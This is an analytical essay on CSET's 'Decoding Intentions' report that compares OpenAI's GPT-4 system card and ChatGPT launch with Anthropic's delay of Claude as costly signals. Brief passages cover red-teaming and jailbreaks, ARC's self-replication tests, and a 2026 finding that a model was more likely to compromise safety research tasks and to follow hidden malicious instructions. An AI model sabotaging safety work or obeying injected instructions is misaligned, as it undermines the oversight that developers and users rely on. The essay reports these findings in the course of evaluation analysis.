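# "Decoding Intentions" on OpenAI and Anthropic: the GPT-4 system card, ChatGPT and the delayed release of Claude

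## What did the report say about OpenAI and Anthropic?

*Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals* is a policy report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It examines how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with artificial intelligence, and how others can tell whether to believe them. A few paragraphs compare two American AI companies: OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of models, and Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and that makes the chatbot Claude. According to the report, OpenAI tried to signal that it cared about safety but partly obscured that signal through its own actions, while Anthropic made its promises more believable by delaying Claude's release.

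When the report came out, Toner sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. She served from 2021 to late 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her about the paper. Axios (2023), citing press reports, called it one source of the tension between Altman and the board. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned after employees protested. Neither the executive summary nor CSET's one-page summary mentions Toner's seat, so an official who read only those would not have learned that one of the three authors helped govern a company in the case study. The omission is weak evidence about how open the authors were, since think tanks usually put such disclosures in the notes on authors rather than in a summary.

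Toner was then CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, and Daniels was its associate director of analysis. Toner has since taken over the center, which prompted ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. They and Imbrie were writing for policymakers. According to the executive summary, private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and their motives may differ from those of the states that host them, so officials have to read the intentions of companies as well as rival governments. A misreading could feed an escalation that nobody wanted. "Decoding Intentions" covers three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties and privacy, and companies' release of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the third case as illustrations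 of a theory, and the dispute over the wording is hard to follow without knowing that theory.

### Why a cost makes a signal believable

An AI developer that doesn't put safety first can still gain by announcing that it does, and it gives up nothing by making the announcement, so outsiders learn very little from it. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a paper on which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner drew, the political scientist Kai Quek explains that people cannot credibly reveal their private intentions when everyone knows they have a reason to bluff, and that the best-known solution is to make a sacrifice that a bluffer probably would not make.

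The idea came into political science from economics. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers can still learn from it because the cost of getting it varies with the quality of the worker. Let *B* be what a sender gains from being believed and *C* the cost of the signal to that sender. The signal separates sincere senders from bluffers if *B* is greater than *C* for the sincere sender and less than *C* for the bluffer. A signal can therefore be costly and still fail to separate them. If *C* is the same for both and the bluffer has at least as much to gain, the bluffer will send any signal that the sincere sender is willing to send.

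In 1997, James Fearon introduced sinking costs and tying hands to the study of international relations as two kinds of costly signal. Quek noticed that they are defined by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. Each property has two possible values, which gives four combinations, and the literature had named only two of them.

| | Cost falls due whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
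|---|---|---|
| Sender pays at the start | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays in the future | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Tying hands means making a public commitment that hurts the sender only if it backs down. One of CSET's AI examples is a public commitment to test and evaluate models, which damages a company's reputation only if the company breaks it.

Sunk costs are costs that the sender pays at the start and cannot recover, whatever it does later. Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems are an example. Outsiders learn about the company from its willingness to spend that money.

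With installment costs, the sender commits to bearing costs in the future instead of the present, as with a program of continuing verification of AI systems. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil, where building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Most real signals mix the two in this way. Unlike sunk costs, installment costs have the weakness that a sender may be able to stop incurring them. Quek argues that when this is possible, the signal may need a tied-hands commitment to make it credible.

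Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender's later actions can offset them. A state that builds bomb shelters spends money now but suffers less if it carries out its threat to fight, which makes the threat more credible. Similarly, an AI company can invest in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. It presumably recovers some of that money if it later deploys its models with care.

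In the executive summary, CSET defines a costly signal more narrowly than this list does, as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to make good on its word. Strictly, that describes tying hands. Sunk and installment costs fall on the sender even if it keeps its word, and "Decoding Intentions" places Anthropic's delay among the installment costs. The comparison therefore needs the wider sense, in which a signal is costly if the sender pays a price for it or will pay one for breaking its word.

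Quek also ran experiments to test whether people respond to costs as the theory predicts. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read a short scenario online in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant saw one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly) and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. Compared with no cost, a high cost made the threat more believable under all four mechanisms, but a low cost did so only when it was reducible. The participants were members of the public judging an imaginary war, so the result may not carry over to regulators judging a software company. Still, it is a reason to ask how large a cost was before giving a company credit for it.

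Less has been written about applying the four mechanisms to AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use the same scheme, which they trace to Quek by way of the CSET report, to ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They are mostly doubtful. Sunk and installment costs fail in this case because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one, and so would make the same sacrifices and wait. Tying hands works only if some audience is able and willing to punish a broken promise. They add that intentions can change, which the standard models assume does not happen. New people take charge, or the same people come to want different things, and a signal that was honest when sent stops being a reliable guide. Their case is extreme, and a chatbot company faces much milder temptations,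 but changes of intention seem to me too familiar from ordinary corporate life to ignore.

### The events behind the comparison

The authors were looking back over about a year.

- Summer 2022: Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and did not release it, giving the need for more internal safety testing as one reason, according to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia.
- August 2022: OpenAI finished training GPT-4, by the account in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*.
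- November 30, 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT. An account that Willison (2023) posted describes an event so low-key that many employees did not notice it. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.
- March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4 together with its system card. Anthropic released Claude to the public in the same month, the date that Wikipedia's *Claude (language model)* gives for the first generation.
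- October 2023: CSET published *Decoding Intentions*.

By the end of August 2022, each company had trained a model that it had not released to the public. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for roughly seven months and in the meantime released ChatGPT, which was built on an older model. Anthropic released nothing to the general public until March 2023.

### The wording of the passage

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner introduce the two companies on an equal footing, as examples of "leading AI companies going beyond public statements" to signal that they mean to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI's example is the system card, a document published with an AI model that describes its risks, how the developer tested it and what the developer did to make it safer. Anthropic's is the decision to delay Claude. The choice is mildly flattering to both companies, since the examples are meant to show conduct that goes further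 than talk.

"Decoding Intentions" says that researchers who wanted to understand the risks of GPT-4 received OpenAI's system card well, but that as a broader signal of the company's commitment to safety, the card "appears to have been less successful". According to the paper, other things OpenAI did had "overshadowed the import of the system card", above all the "blockbuster release" of ChatGPT four months before GPT-4. The paper is tentative about whether the signal failed but quite definite about why it did.

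"Decoding Intentions" makes some allowance for OpenAI. The company had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview" and had built it on GPT-3.5, a less advanced model that its other customers were already using widely. The paper says this is "presumably why" OpenAI saw no need to carry out or publish testing as detailed as it later did for GPT-4. As "presumably" indicates, this is a guess about the company's reasoning. It is also about the closest the paper comes to faulting OpenAI's own safety work on ChatGPT, and it is presented more as an explanation than as a criticism.

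"Decoding Intentions" criticizes ChatGPT's release for its effect on other companies. It says the release created a sense of urgency inside the large technology companies, and that competitors "sought to accelerate or circumvent internal safety and ethics review processes", with Google's fast-track "green lane" for product approvals as an example. The paper states this as fact but is more cautious in interpreting it, saying that the result "seems strikingly similar" to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety work for fear of falling behind the others. OpenAI itself had said it wanted to avoid such a race. The paper also mentions criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of the people who label its data, and "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get around a chatbot's safety controls.

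*Decoding Intentions* concludes from this "muddled overall picture" that deliberate signals can be overshadowed by "actions that were not designed to reveal intent". CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* puts the same point first in its list of lessons for policymakers, warning that not all signals are intentional. On this reading, OpenAI sent a deliberate signal with the GPT-4 system card, but the public mostly noticed the one it sent unintentionally by launching ChatGPT.

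"Decoding Intentions" is warmer about Anthropic. It describes a deliberate decision by the company not to turn its technology into a product, so as to avoid "stoking the flames of AI hype". That phrase refers to what Anthropic wanted to avoid, not to OpenAI, though readers will hardly miss the contrast with the preceding paragraph on ChatGPT. In the sentence that caused most of the trouble, the paper then says that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic was showing its willingness to avoid the kind of "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

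Read with the earlier paragraph, that sentence refers to competitors who cut corners by hurrying their reviews in response to ChatGPT's release. "Decoding Intentions" does not say that OpenAI cut corners, and the words "appeared to" stop short of saying that its release made others do so. But "frantic" and "corner-cutting" are strong words compared with "less successful" and "muddled", and someone who read the sentence alone could easily take it as a description of OpenAI's own behavior.

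"Decoding Intentions" says Anthropic achieved its aim through installment costs, which it defines here as "fixed costs that cannot be offset over time". This definition omits the feature that distinguishes installment costs from sunk costs, that the sender incurs them later, but the paper restores it when it describes the cost as "potential future revenue losses". It says that, judged by the study's own framework, Anthropic made its safety promises more believable by accepting those possible losses. The qualifier makes the claim a deduction: Anthropic accepted a cost, costs make signals credible, so its commitments became more credible. The paper's claim about the system card, by contrast, concerns how an actual audience responded.

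"Decoding Intentions" also gives Anthropic's motive for delaying Claude's release. It says the company wanted to "promote industry norms" and help build shared expectations of responsible development, not to win back the lost revenue later through a larger market share. Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives directly, which is the reason for studying costly signals. Yet the paper states this motive as fact, without a "presumably" or "appears", although it hedged when guessing at OpenAI's.

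## Did ChatGPT's launch undercut the GPT-4 system card?

The GPT-4 system card is the last part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It runs to about thirty pages before its references and follows forty pages mostly about the model's performance on exams and benchmarks. OpenAI credited the format to the "model cards" that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed in 2019, Facebook's system cards, and OpenAI's own April 2022 risk document for the image generator DALL·E 2.

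### What OpenAI tested and found

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, the month it finished training GPT-4. More than 50 experts took part, from fields including cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Their main job was red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. OpenAI acknowledged that most of them had university or industry careers and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced the risks they looked for. It thanked many of them by name and said that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans for the model.

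The card covers twelve kinds of risk. Some were familiar from older models, such as invented facts, hateful text, bias and disinformation. Others related more to what a stronger model might enable, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. Testers found that GPT-4 could in some cases save a would-be weapons maker several hours of research compared with a search engine, though its answers were often vague or wrong. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools and had it find purchasable compounds similar to a leukemia drug. The tester ordered one and received it at a home address.

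OpenAI printed answers from two versions of the model side by side. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards, while GPT-4-launch was the version for release. When testers asked how to kill the most people with one dollar and which websites sell unlicensed guns, GPT-4-early offered suggestions and GPT-4-launch declined. But when a tester wanted an antisemitic sentence that Twitter would not remove, GPT-4-launch still wrote a more polite version of one. OpenAI said it had picked the examples by hand, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

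Most of the improvement came from further training. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then used that model's scores to train GPT-4. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 a written rubric and had it sort answers into categories such as proper refusals, evasive refusals, forbidden content and acceptable replies. OpenAI rewarded refusals of requests it knew to be harmful, but not of requests it knew to be safe.

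OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, these figures also gave the public a rough idea of how the product it had been using since November compared with GPT-4.

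The testing was weakest on the most dramatic risk, that a model might copy itself to new computers and acquire resources on its own. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could do this and found it ineffective. But ARC did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better, and it could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both the released version and the further training.

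### What OpenAI wrote about racing

Under the heading "Acceleration" in the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI said it was concerned that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up the development of more powerful AI. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI called the method experimental and did not publish the size of either effect. It did not wait the six months, and it did not explain why in that passage.

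OpenAI then added that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration, particularly when the product makes new capabilities accessible. It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits that launch very well. Seven months later, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner argued in CSET's "Decoding Intentions" that ChatGPT's inconspicuous launch had set off a rush and overshadowed the system card. OpenAI had already more or less conceded the point about the rush in the system card itself.

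### What the card cost, and what OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not say how much the testing cost. The time its staff and the outside experts spent on it was a sunk cost. The delay probably cost OpenAI more, because it could have been selling GPT-4 in those months.

Both costs should count for less, though. The training that taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests was part of the same process that made it more useful, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on about 70% of prompts. A company that cared only about sales would have paid for much of this training anyway. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also got an early look. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications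 Today.

The admissions are harder to explain as good business. OpenAI published a working jailbreak and called it one of the most effective ways to break the model at the time. It described its safeguards as limited and, in some cases, brittle. It also reported that its own forecasters thought a later launch would reduce a risk it said it feared. Critics could quote all of this, and a company that was bluffing would have been inclined to leave it out. Although publishing a flaw makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding it, these admissions are the closest the card comes to a costly signal.

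But OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. The appeal to competition fits poorly with a warning about racing, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the secrecy was due to each reason. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give more technical details to third parties. These statements could have tied its hands, but OpenAI gave no date, named no auditor and set no standard for judging whether it had broken its word.

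The card was a costly signal of modest strength. It is decent evidence that OpenAI would put up with some delay and embarrassment for safety, but not that it would let a competitor go first.

### Why ChatGPT came without a similar document

"Decoding Intentions" guesses that earlier use of GPT-3.5 made detailed safety documents seem unnecessary, which is a plausible description of OpenAI's thinking. It fits the low expectations inside the company and the "research preview" label, which developers give to an unfinished product they release partly to see how people use it.

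The model's age does less to justify launching ChatGPT without a system card. ChatGPT gave the general public access to the model through a simple chat window, and OpenAI urged developers in the GPT-4 card to plan their tests around who the users are and where the model will run. By that standard, a new product needs a new assessment even if its model is old. OpenAI also knew the format, having written about DALL·E 2's risks seven months before ChatGPT appeared.

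In its executive summary, CSET uses the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal, and notes that the signals may complement or contradict each other. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 look contradictory. Someone who compared them could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI documented risks carefully when it expected people to be watching.

### Did rivals hurry, and did safety review suffer?

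There is strong evidence that ChatGPT caused urgency. The New York Times reported in January 2023, in a story that Khaleej Times reprinted, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since 2019 but returned to review its AI strategy. A council of senior executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, and Google now planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. The reporters relied on an internal slide presentation as well as unnamed insiders. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that might have rivaled ChatGPT, but had offered it to only a small number of people, so ChatGPT mainly changed Google's willingness to release such products.

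There is strong evidence that the urgency also weakened safety review at Google. According to the slides, Google used the "Green Lane" to push the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. It prioritized factual accuracy and safety in its planned chatbot search, but set a lower bar for other products, where it aimed to curb problems such as toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. The Times cautioned that the consequences were not yet clear.

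Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg story based on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers. According to the story, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the group that upholds the company's AI principles in December 2022 that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness might be enough for a launch. When Google asked staff to try its new chatbot, Bard, one employee wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message begging the company not to release Bard.

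In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. According to Communications Today, she said that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had decided on a limited launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Some Google staff also thought that the company had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. People disagree about whether Google's review failed or its reviewers were simply overruled, but much less about whether Google had become more willing to overrule cautious reviewers. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was a reason for the change.

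However, Google's safety staff already had troubles, and its review system was in poor shape, before ChatGPT put pressure on it. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that a significant turning point came when Google pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Gebru in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021.

ChatGPT's launch may have made Microsoft go faster, but it cannot explain decisions the company had already made. Employees raised concerns about Microsoft's planned chatbot ten months before GPT-4 came out, and Nadella had decided by the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready. That October, before ChatGPT launched, the company moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at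 that moment about things they could fix later, which does sound like a race. The company laid off the rest of the ethics team in the middle of that month. Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's responsible AI work, said hundreds of employees remained on ethics efforts.

Microsoft also added pressure. Mollman (2023) reported in February that it had surprised Google by bringing AI to its Bing search engine so quickly. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described cuts to ethics teams at several companies as a consequence of the race, but these cuts are also ambiguous evidence. Google's responsible AI team lost at least three members that January, as part of layoffs that affected about 12,000 people across Google and its parent company.

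Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote of "competitors", but the evidence is solid for only one, Google. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor, and was already moving in the same direction.

### Did any of this change how outsiders read the card?

The least supported claims in the CSET passage are about how researchers and the wider public received the system card. "Decoding Intentions" has footnotes for the urgency, the green lane and the criticism of OpenAI, but none for these claims. Toner and her co-authors may well have known what researchers thought. Andrew Lohn, whom OpenAI thanked as a tester, had co-written a CSET report on disinformation, and OpenAI took its definition of red-teaming from a 2020 paper that had Toner among its many authors. These connections gave them a good view of what specialists thought, but not of what the wider public thought.

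There is also no baseline for comparison, because ChatGPT came out before the card. By the spring of 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, so hardly anyone can have read the card without already having an opinion of OpenAI. Showing that ChatGPT weakened the signal would require a survey of regulators or journalists, or at least a record of people who cited ChatGPT as their reason for discounting the card. An open letter published the same month as the card is suggestive. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, so the card had clearly not reassured them. But GPT-4's own abilities could explain their alarm just as well as ChatGPT could.

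The card might have failed as a broad signal even if ChatGPT had never existed, because few people outside the field read thirty pages of technical prose at the back of a longer paper. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture that ChatGPT "overshadowed" the card, but "Decoding Intentions" should have presented this as a conjecture.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI could have replied that a wide release lets society learn about a technology while it is still fairly weak. The system card partly supports this argument. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false and used them to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts. Most of the prompts it used to teach GPT-4 when to refuse came from real traffic by users who had consented. Without earlier releases, GPT-4 would probably have been less safe.

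Some people at Google held similar views. Insurance Journal quotes Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on Google's chatbots, who saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red. Others at the company believed that public feedback helps a new technology improve faster.

This is a good argument for releasing ChatGPT in some form. It is a weaker argument for releasing it without a safety document, since OpenAI could have learned just as much from users with one in place. It also doesn't address the race, because OpenAI got the data while the hurried reviews happened at a company it didn't control. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how much damage those reviews let through, which nobody seems to have measured.

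### System cards in 2026

System cards were a little unusual in March 2023, but they have since become routine and much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic published one of 244 pages, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an article from the University of Maryland. If every leading company publishes system cards, outsiders have to look at the contents to tell which companies are careful.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that one of the company's new models was worse than its predecessor at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative text, by a statistically significant margin. It also said that OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content was no longer useful because recent models passed it almost perfectly. AEI, a Washington think tank, concluded from the card that companies should measure and report how readable a model's reasoning is to people.

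OpenAI's disclosures about training data, by contrast, have changed very little since GPT-4. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said that the data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes that sentence and scores it zero on explaining how the company acquired its data. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence for GPT-5.

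ARC's 2022 problem of testing something other than the released model also recurred. Zvi complained in December 2024, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, that OpenAI's o1 card largely did not test the version that customers received. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a subtler objection to Anthropic's Claude 4 card in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a company repeats this until a snapshot passes most of the tests, and then releases that snapshot, the released model is certain to pass most of them, so its passing scores are much weaker evidence that it is safe.

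In July 2026, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published the broadest recent comparison of system cards. It compared Anthropic's card for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The centre found similar practices at the other companies, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, read eight such documents from four companies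 and also concluded that the evidence most important to a release decision can remain inside the company.

Simula was most critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The British government's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and the model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. Anthropic included both results, but Simula thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 contained comparable setbacks. Anthropic also disclosed that it would degrade Fable's performance, without telling the user, if a classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced language models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* soon cited this disclosure in arguing that companies owe the public firmer guarantees about how their models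 behave in use.

A company that only wanted to look careful would have been tempted to leave out disclosures like these, as it would the jailbreak and the forecasts in the earlier GPT-4 card. The seven-fold figure is the most telling, because a body outside Anthropic produced it and Anthropic still published it.

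## Was holding back Claude a costly signal of restraint?

Anthropic's delay ought to be the stronger of the two signals that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared, because keeping a model off the market loses a company customers, while publishing a system card takes some time and causes some embarrassment. Whether it was stronger depends on how much Anthropic expected to give up, and on whether a company that cared only about sales would have done the same.

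### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a long statement of strategy published on March 8, covers the decision in two sentences. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, a little earlier than Wikipedia's date, and had prioritized safety research over public release. It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Based on these dates, the delay lasted nine months to a year.

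The two sentences come from a passage explaining that Anthropic publishes little about making models more capable because it does not want to speed up progress. Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic said it believed that useful safety research needs very large models, since some dangers may appear only in them and some safety methods work only on them, but that building such models could hasten the spread of dangerous technology. Keeping Claude in the lab let Anthropic do the research with less risk of acceleration. The same reasoning implies that Anthropic could stop waiting at some point, because a release adds less to the race once other companies' products have nearly caught up.

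Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. When another company released a chatbot, Anthropic decided that the race had started and went ahead with its own release. Amodei thought the world had probably "gained a few months". His account is compatible with the 2023 explanation, which did not mention an arms race, but he gave it knowing how things had turned out. Neither explanation mentions promoting industry norms, which is the motive given in the CSET passage.

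### How much did waiting cost?

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by making it. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, which gives some idea of what that lead was worth. Anthropic then spent about three years catching up, according to a Reuters story that Daily Sabah reprinted as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026).

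In October 2025 CSET put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $13 billion a year. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page and not a very strong source, estimates Anthropic's at an annual rate of $9 billion in 2025, up from $1–2 billion in 2024. The true gap was probably wider than the $4 billion these figures suggest because, as Daily Sabah explains, Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the part it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what is left after it pays Microsoft.

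The delay cannot explain the whole $4 billion gap, since OpenAI also had Microsoft's backing and a very strong model in GPT-4. If it explains between a tenth and a half of the gap, which is a guess, it was costing Anthropic $400 million to $2 billion a year by late 2025. Even the lower figure is large for a company that had taken in $1–2 billion the year before.

Anthropic's disadvantage did not last. Reuters dates the change to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code. The Deep View reported figures from the expenses company Ramp showing that, by July 2026, 77% of organizations that had adopted the most advanced language models were using Anthropic's. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI's leaders were playing down the fact that Anthropic would list on the stock market before OpenAI.

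These are the actual costs, but a signal's meaning depends on the costs the sender expected. A company that unknowingly gives up a fortune has shown very little about its values. Even OpenAI's own staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. If people at Anthropic underestimated demand as badly, they thought they were giving up a modest head start. Amodei says they could see how powerful the models were, but the popularity of chatbots took the industry by surprise.

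### Was it an installment cost?

CSET calls the delay an installment cost. Its executive summary defines this as a price that the sender pays in the future instead of the present, which is close to Quek's definition. The passage on Anthropic defines it more loosely, as fixed costs that the sender cannot offset over time. This second definition fits Anthropic awkwardly, because the company later made up so much of the ground it had lost.

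By Quek's definition, the right label depends on when Anthropic sent the signal. In his example of the American nuclear base, even the cost of construction is an installment cost when the United States announces the plan, because it still lies ahead. Anthropic announced nothing in 2022, and by the time it described the delay in March 2023, the sales it had already missed were a sunk cost. Most of the losses from its weaker position in the consumer market were still to come, and it could no longer avoid them. These later losses match what Quek calls the pure type of installment cost, in which the sender is irrevocably committed. They were probably also larger than the sunk cost, so CSET's label is defensible if one uses the summary's definition and treats the delay as a mixed case.

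During 2022, the delay was a much weaker signal. Anthropic could have launched Claude at any time and had made no public commitment to wait, so anyone who heard about the delay then had little reason to expect it to last.

### When waiting reveals a company's type

An example with invented numbers shows what had to be true for the signal to work. Suppose a company is either safety-minded or purely commercial, and outsiders at first think the two equally likely. For either type, it is worth 10 if outsiders are certain the company is safety-minded, perhaps because recruiting becomes easier. It is worth 5 if they are 50% confident of this, and nothing if they are sure the company is purely commercial. The safety-minded company loses 3 by waiting, since it wants time for research anyway, while the commercial company loses 15.

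The safety-minded company waits, because waiting leaves it with 10 − 3 = 7, which is better than nothing. The commercial company releases its product immediately, because waiting would leave it with 10 − 15 = −5. Outsiders who see a company wait can therefore be sure that it is the safety-minded type.

With a cost of waiting of 4 instead of 15, and everything else the same, the commercial company would gain 10 − 4 = 6 by imitating the other if waiting still convinced outsiders, so it waits too. Outsiders then learn nothing from the delay, and their estimate stays at 50%. Both companies still keep waiting, because the commercial one gets 5 − 4 = 1 and the other gets 5 − 3 = 2. If either released at once, outsiders would conclude that it was commercial and it would get zero.

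Judging Anthropic therefore depends most on how much waiting would have cost a purely commercial company in its position in 2022, which nobody has measured.

### Other reasons to wait

Anthropic may have lost little by holding Claude back. Claude may not have been ready for the public. Running a popular chatbot also takes a great deal of computing power, and Anthropic, then about a year old, may not have had enough to serve a million users.

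ChatGPT's history is a good reply to the first point, since people used it despite its flaws. Anthropic could presumably have released something equally flawed. The point about computing power is harder to answer. Anthropic could have launched despite a shortage by selling access to a few customers or keeping a waiting list. But a shortage would have limited what a launch could earn, and therefore how much Anthropic gave up by waiting.

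A different objection is that outsiders learned about the delay only as it was ending. In 2022 Anthropic had not told regulators or the public that it was holding anything back, so the delay could not signal restraint to them. It can hardly have promoted industry norms during the months when it was costing Anthropic sales. On the other hand, a company that makes a sacrifice privately is less likely to be doing it to win praise, so the silence is mild evidence that Anthropic's motives were good. That evidence is weaker because Anthropic disclosed the delay in the same month that it brought Claude to market.

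The story is also hard to check. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers can show good intentions, lists "fakeability" among the things to consider, meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for. Any company can claim that it had an impressive model in the lab last year. Some of the best outside evidence that Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 comes from reporting that makes the delay look less useful.

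### Did Claude set off ChatGPT?

Reuters reported in June 2026 that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of Anthropic. According to the story as published by Daily Sabah, some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" in 2022, and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Reuters attributed both the March plan and Altman's order to four people familiar with the matter.

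Some people had suspected this much earlier. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated a roughly 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone had seen or heard about a demo of Claude. Another replied that Anthropic still deserved credit for its restraint, since OpenAI was the one that chose to release a product. In the forum's discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter worried that the two companies, both supposedly focused on safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other.

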